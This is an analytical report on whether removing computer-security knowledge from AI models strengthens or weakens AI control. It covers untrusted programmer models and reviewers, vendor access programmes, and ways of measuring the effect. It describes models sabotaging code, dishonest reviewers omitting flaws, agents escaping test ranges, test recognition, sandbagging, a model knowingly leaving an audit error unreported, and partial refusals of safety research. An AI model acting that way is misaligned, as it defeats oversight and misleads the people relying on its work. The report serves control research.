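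| Method | Training cost | Version with biology | Version without biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs | 2 runs | 100% | 5% |
| SGTM, standard settings | 1 run | 15% | 1% |
| SGTM, looser settings | 1 run | 70% | 12% |
| Filtered run, biology added later | 1.03 runs | About 100% | 5% |

On these figures, adding the material later beats SGTM's looser settings on both versions, with about 3% more training. SGTM may still be the better choice when a filter would miss much of the unwanted text, the problem it was designed for. Shilov and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that models may learn material less well after pretraining than during it. A model given the material later might therefore predict security text well but still be worse at using the knowledge in a review.

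All the figures in the table come from models with 254 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues repeated the removal with military topics and got similar results, but they didn't try computer security. Removal also left the standard SGTM model only as good at neighbouring subjects (medicine, chemistry and environmental science) as an ordinary model trained with 62% of the computing power. For security, the neighbouring subject is programming, which the untrusted model needs for its job.

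### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as "the same underlying model", and they cost the same to use. Fable is generally available, but its safeguard classifiers flag risky requests about security and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that flagged security requests usually go to Opus 4.8 instead, as with Fable 5. Mythos is available only to organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted.

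On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Fable has all of Mythos's security knowledge, so a company that used Fable as its untrusted programmer couldn't make an inability argument. Fable's classifiers might still be useful as an extra monitor, because they could block an attack whether the idea came from the user or the model.

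Security professionals can apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* used to have a single level of access and now has three:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
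| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three levels cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic bans some activities at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference. It also requires customers to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt.

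Higher levels of access have stricter security requirements. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and access keys that the customer replaces at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red teams must also run background checks and control their outgoing network connections. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

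Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the models for its clients needs separate permission, and under the managed-service option its clients receive only finished work that its staff have reviewed. In an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic also said it was more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the abilities might be passed on or put to other uses.

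### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It then added more access levels and a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). In August it introduced "Blue" and "Red" tiers and a restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*).

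The programme is now part of a project called Daybreak. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. After approval, an administrator must enable access for each user or project. In OpenAI's coding app, users can then switch on reduced refusals for a request.

The earlier terms in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* limited approved users to lawful, authorised work. OpenAI also told customers to keep this access separate from their public products, and warned that buying a contract did not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

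OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic by training separate models for security work. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes the latest, GPT-6 Cyber, as a version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released it first to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). But OpenAI added security training to GPT-6 Cyber without removing security knowledge from ordinary GPT-6 Astra, which had enough to compromise UK AISI's hardest cyber range.

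### Why vetting customers doesn't control the model

These programmes are designed to stop malicious customers, so they check who the customer is. In AI control, the adversary is the model, and it has the same knowledge and intentions whoever is using it. UK AISI is about as trustworthy as a customer can be, yet the agents it tested in July still took harmful actions that it had not asked for.

Anthropic's tools for defenders show a similar difference. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that risk is greatest when a user can instruct a model directly. The company's Claude Security product therefore uses a Mythos model to scan a customer's code but returns only a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and the customer cannot ask the scanner for an exploit.

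This does little to stop a scanner that is acting against the customer. Such a model could leave a flaw off the list or put a new one in a suggested repair. Anthropic requires a human to approve every repair, which would help against inserted flaws but not omitted ones. Some of the other requirements, such as controls on outgoing connections, would help against a misbehaving model as well as a dishonest employee.

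Rathi and Radford point out that, for dual-use knowledge, developers care more about what a model will do for its users than about what it is able to do. This explains why companies prefer classifiers, which they can adjust for each customer. That priority makes sense for preventing misuse, but AI control depends on the model's underlying ability.

### Keeping the attacker in a test range

Zhuo and colleagues divide the roles differently. They doubt developers can filter out attack skill, so they would train agents to attack, confine them to closed environments, and give other agents only the results. Their concern is criminals, but a company could use the same arrangement against its own untrusted model.

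The attacking agents would work in cyber ranges that closely copy real systems but have no route to the public internet. The ranges would keep tamper-evident logs of every tool the agents used and every failure. Developers would measure each new version's attack skill and use the result to decide where it could run. When an agent found and confirmed a flaw, the developers would turn the record of the attack into suggested repairs and automatic tests. They would also use these records to train defensive agents that specialise in detecting flaws, explaining their causes and fixing them. Developers would deploy only the defensive agents outside the ranges.

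The main attraction for the company is that it can check much of what the attacking agent produces. A good test fails on the flawed code and passes once an engineer has repaired it, whatever the intentions of the agent that found the flaw. The agent would also supply the attack-based tests that PRECEPT needs to write its security guidance. But the company couldn't tell whether the agent had found other flaws and not reported them.

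The proposal also depends on a range that agents can't leave, but in the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents, agents reached systems outside their test environments. Any error in the setup is more dangerous when the range holds the company's most skilled attacker and gives it constant practice.

The idea of a purely defensive agent is in some tension with Zhuo and colleagues' own argument against filtering. If an attacker can work out new attacks by reasoning about code, an agent that is good at explaining the causes of flaws could probably do so too. The researchers say defensive agents would not inherit an attacker's "dangerous action space", which suggests the separation depends partly on what the agents are allowed to do. They offer no experiment that shows how much attack skill a defensive agent would pick up.

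They also acknowledge that records of complex real attacks are scarce, partly because publishing them raises ethical concerns. They add that current agents tend to use general programming tools and handle specialised security tools badly. Because training a model to behave may not be enough to keep attack skills in responsible hands, they suggest having the surrounding system enforce access controls.

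### Which model should have the knowledge?

A reviewer with security knowledge is useful only if it reports what it finds. Suppose an honest, knowledgeable reviewer misses 20% of sabotage attempts, and a dishonest one lets them all through. Write *r* for the probability that the reviewer is dishonest when the programmer is. The overall miss rate is then

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 20%

If a weaker trusted model without the knowledge misses 40%, the knowledgeable reviewer is better only when *r* is below 25%. All these figures are invented. To estimate *r*, the company needs to know how likely the reviewer is to be dishonest when the programmer is, which may be far higher than the chance that it is dishonest in general.

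This is a serious drawback of the cheaper ways to make two versions. Two models from one SGTM run are identical except for the deleted part, and adding material later changes a model only slightly. If training gave the programmer bad intentions, the other version probably has them too. The knowledgeable reviewer would miss 92% of attempts with *r* at 90%, compared with 24% with *r* at 5%, which might be realistic for a model with a very different training history.

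The company could reduce the danger by using the doubtful reviewer alongside the trusted one and investigating a change if either flags it. The doubtful reviewer could then add false alarms, but it couldn't cancel the trusted model's warnings. If the two err independently, both would miss 37% of attempts when *r* is 90% and about 10% when *r* is 5%.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that security researchers set. This training is meant to make a knowledgeable model trustworthy, and it addresses the behaviour seen in the July test. But such training might fail without anyone noticing.

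The alternative is to teach security to a small model the company already trusts. CyberPal's results suggest training can add the knowledge, but the small models Huang and colleagues trained still couldn't reliably tell vulnerable code from repaired code. If the trusted model's weak point is its reasoning, keeping security text in its training data won't make it a good reviewer, and it may fall further behind the programmer as the programmer improves.

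### Keeping the two versions apart

Knowledge can also pass from the reviewer to the programmer during ordinary work. A useful review comment explains what is wrong with the code and sometimes how an attacker could exploit it. The filtered biology models answered well once the missing facts were in the prompt, so a filtered programmer could probably learn from such comments too. If the company later trained the programmer on its review records, the programmer would keep what it learned.

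The company could send detailed findings to human engineers alone and tell the programmer only what the code must check. PRECEPT's results suggest that such instructions are enough for many repairs. But engineers would then have to translate the findings into instructions, which takes time they could spend investigating sabotage.

The company would also have to test both versions after each round of further training, to confirm that the programmer still lacked the knowledge and that the reviewer could still use it. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two months after Opus 5, so a developer working at that pace would have to repeat these tests several times a year.

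## How could the net effect be measured?

No published study appears to have directly measured whether removing security knowledge makes AI control stronger or weaker. A fair test would compare models that differ only in their security knowledge. It would measure how often the untrusted model's attacks succeed, how often reviewers miss them, and how much useful work the models complete. Most existing evaluations measure only the attacker, and some can make a model look much less capable than it is.

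### What a fair comparison needs

Matching the models is the expensive part. If the two versions also differ in size or general training, as Opus 5 and Mythos 5 probably did, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from security knowledge. Roland and colleagues matched their filtered and unfiltered models properly, but those models had only 800 million parameters and were far too weak to attack a company network. A developer would have to match versions of a model good enough to work as a programmer. Both versions would need the same amount of training, so that the filtered one isn't worse just because it was trained on less text.

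The test also needs reviewers with and without the security knowledge. It has to measure how often they miss the attacks a filtered programmer would use, because those may differ from an unfiltered model's attacks and may be missed at a different rate.

Missed attacks are harder to count than caught ones, because evaluators can count only the attacks they know about. UK AISI had this problem with a monitor that looked for models cheating in its evaluations. The institute estimated how much the monitor missed by running it on cheating that people had already found by hand, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by planting flaws themselves, but those flaws may be easier to spot than the ones a capable model would choose.

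The fair measure is harm per completed task, because a model that does nothing is perfectly safe. In the invented figures from the start, filtering only the programmer cuts the share of sabotage attempts that end in harm from 10% to 6%. But if the filtered model is also a worse programmer and needs five runs to finish what the unfiltered model finished in three, it has five opportunities for sabotage instead of three, which cancels the benefit (5 × 6% = 3 × 10%).

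Evaluators can record the useful work a model fails to do as well as the risk it poses. When UK AISI tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage safety research, it also counted how often the model partly refused to help with that research. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 partly refused in 11.1% of cases, compared with 7.2% for Mythos 5.

### From a risk to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies an inability argument to hacking. The developer concentrates on the easiest ways of causing harm, since a model that can't manage those probably can't manage harder ones. The developer then tests the model on stand-in tasks, such as one set of capture-the-flag challenges for finding flaws and another for exploiting them, and has to show that it scores below the level considered dangerous.

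The argument depends on how well the tasks represent the real risk. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on, and that scores on separate tasks may not reflect what a model can do when it combines skills. They also define the danger level for a human attacker, as the point where the model lets a non-expert perform like someone more skilled. In AI control, the attacker is the model itself, so the danger level would have to depend on what the company's sandbox and reviewers can stop.

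Multiple-choice questions are a particularly poor measure of security skill. They overstated GPT-4o's skill, since it answered most questions correctly but failed most of the actual challenges. After security knowledge is removed, they can understate a strong model's skill, because the model may reconstruct the missing knowledge by reasoning.

### How hard the testers try

When the threat is a sophisticated attacker, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep refining the model's tools, prompts and fine-tuning until further effort brings little improvement. UK AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025.

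The computing budget alone can change the result a great deal. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests that varied how many tokens a model could use on each task. Models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million, that rose to 14 hours.

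Testing with a small token budget could make removal look more effective than it is. In its cyber tests, UK AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Suppose each doubling adds five points, and removal makes the model use four times as many tokens to get the same result. The filtered model would then score ten points lower than the unfiltered model at any fixed budget, but would match the unfiltered model's score if given four times the budget. Testing at only one budget could lead evaluators to conclude that the model had lost some ability, when it had mostly become slower. Slowing a model down can still help control if a monitor is watching, but it doesn't support an inability argument.

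Good elicitation of a filtered model also has to include the kind of documents that the developer removed, since the filtered biology models did well once they were given the relevant text. A test without such documents would be unrealistic, because a programming model will usually have access to them.

Retraining tests whether the model lacks the ability or merely doesn't show it, but even a thorough attempt can mislead. Goemans and colleagues point out that a government might have a private collection of software flaws that makes better training material than anything the testers have. The training examples might also suit the model badly, so that it fails to copy them even though it could have succeeded in its own way. To allow for this, they suggest setting the threshold for danger conservatively low.

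Some failures have nothing to do with the model's ability. In one UK AISI cyber evaluation, a configuration mistake made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. A table of scores would show only a failed task, so evaluators have to read what the model did before they treat a failure as evidence of inability.

### Easy tests and undefended networks

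Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its tests of Opus 5 because the best models were scoring at or near the maximum. A saturated test like this can hide the effect of removing security knowledge. If the filtered and unfiltered models both score close to 100%, the removal will seem to have done nothing, even if it would matter on harder tasks.

An easy test can hide a large difference between models. On a set of network attack challenges, Irregular measured success rates of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, both OpenAI models. On the much harder Zero Energy range, UK AISI found that Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every completed run. But a very hard test can hide partial ability, since Sol's score of zero doesn't show how close it came to succeeding.

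Old test material can also distort the measurement. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have read about the older ones during training. If so, filtering out those write-ups would lower the score on the old benchmark but do little to stop the model from exploiting a flaw that nobody had written about.

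Most cyber ranges also have no active defenders. UK AISI told Anthropic that the ranges it used for Opus 5 recorded detections but that nobody acted on them. In the two-rate calculation, testing on such a range measures how often attacks succeed but fixes the miss rate at 100%. If a filtered model still completed the attack but set off ten times as many alarms, its score would not change, although a real security team would probably have stopped the attack. Evaluators could capture some of this difference by comparing the alarms recorded for the filtered and unfiltered models. UK AISI says it is developing ranges with active defences.

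### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test. UK AISI asked several Claude models to distinguish records of real use from imitations AISI had made, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time, Mythos 5 88% and Opus 5 95%. When nobody asked, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs of the same evaluation. A developer who relied on such remarks would badly underestimate how well the model can recognise a test.

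A model's recognition that it is being tested can also affect its work without appearing in its written reasoning. Anthropic gave an early version of Opus 5 an expense report to audit, with no mention of grading. The model noticed that it was counting one receipt twice and wrote that it would point this out. At the same moment, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced phrases about a lenient grader. The final answer counted the receipt twice and didn't mention it. Such translations are approximate. In its report on Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the effects of test recognition on behaviour as modest so far.

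Removing security knowledge could also affect how well a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that has read hundreds of accounts of hacking competitions can probably identify a practice exercise more easily than one that has read none. If the model without this knowledge attacked more often in a simulation, it might have done so because it believed the simulation was real. Evaluators would need to measure how well each version recognises the test before comparing anything else.

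### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, would be more damaging to an inability argument, because the argument relies on the model's failures being genuine. In late 2025 UK AISI reported that some models could sandbag when told to, but that it had no evidence of any doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). The institute also compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

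Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 850 transcripts from its tests of Opus 5's dangerous abilities, 200 of them from cyber tests. An AI grader flagged 18 as suspicious or strange. In 16 of these, the model had found a way to get extra points from the grading system but didn't use it because that would have been cheating. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results, but it calls the audit lightweight. Even if every case were visible in a transcript, finding none in the 200 cyber transcripts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

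Fine-tuning is a stronger check because a model that is hiding an ability would struggle to keep failing while training rewarded it for right answers. Goemans and colleagues think it could do so only after a sudden, large jump in ability. If a filtered model's performance recovered quickly during fine-tuning, either the removal had only suppressed the knowledge or the model had been holding back, and the inability argument would fail in both cases.

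### How long an inability argument lasts

UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* advises developers to become less confident as a model's scores approach the danger level. A small mistake about what the tests measure, or about where the danger level lies, hardly matters when the model is far below that level but could change the conclusion when the model is close. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a cyber inability argument and found this difficult.

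Each argument also applies to only one model. A developer could have argued that GPT-5.6 Sol was unable to compromise a network like Zero Energy, but that argument would not have applied to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had rated Sol and earlier models "High" for cyber ability, and it couldn't rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra.

An inability argument can expire without a new model release, because a later version of the same model may be more capable. For example, UK AISI had already published results for Mythos Preview when it received a later version, which became the first model to complete the Cooling Tower range.

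New information can weaken a safety argument even if the model stays the same. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that the incidents in cyber evaluations had made it less certain. Goemans and colleagues want developers to write down in advance how they will revise an argument and how they would take a model offline if it failed. They concede that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

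### How many trials are enough?

A well-designed test can still be too small. In Chacko and colleagues' analysis of 180 runs, the success rate rose from 77.8% with the least written guidance to 86.7% with the most, but each figure came from only 45 runs. For independent trials, a standard formula gives the number that each condition needs:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

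Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% significance level, which means that if there were no real difference, the test would report one only 5% of the time. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these values,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.173 + 0.116) ÷ 0.0889² ≈ 287

or roughly 290 runs in each condition. With 45, the chance of detecting a true difference of this size was only about 20%.

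Even 290 runs would be too few if many of them repeated the same tasks, because a model that succeeds at a task once is likely to succeed at it again. The 45 runs in each condition were three attempts at each of 15 challenges. If *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, then *k* attempts at each of *m* tasks give as much information as

*mk* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs. With 15 tasks and an invented correlation of 0.5, the results are:

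| Attempts per task | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 150 | 27 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 29.7 |

Repeating the 15 tasks would never give the researchers more than the equivalent of 30 independent runs, so they would need more tasks. At the same correlation, Anthropic's 410 ExploitBench runs, which cover 41 flaws, would be equivalent to about 75 independent runs.

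The formula overstates the uncertainty when both conditions use the same tasks, as they did in the 180 runs. Researchers can then compare results task by task, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't obscure the difference between conditions. But the effect of guidance, or of removing knowledge, may also vary from task to task, and repeating a few tasks can't show how it varies across the rest. UK AISI accounts for variation between tasks and between runs when it estimates the length of task that models can complete. It recalculates each estimate 1,000 times from random selections of its tasks and of the runs on each task. The estimates for the best models are still very uncertain, partly because only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more.

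The reviewer's side of the comparison could need far more trials, because good reviewers rarely miss anything. Suppose, as in an earlier invented example, that review misses only 2% of attempts and that removal cuts the attacks' success rate from 50% to 30%. If the miss rate then rises to 3.3%, the benefit is canceled. By the same formula, detecting that increase would take about 2,300 independent sabotage attempts for each version of the reviewer, whereas the comparison of CodeRabbit and PRGuard used 31 pull requests.
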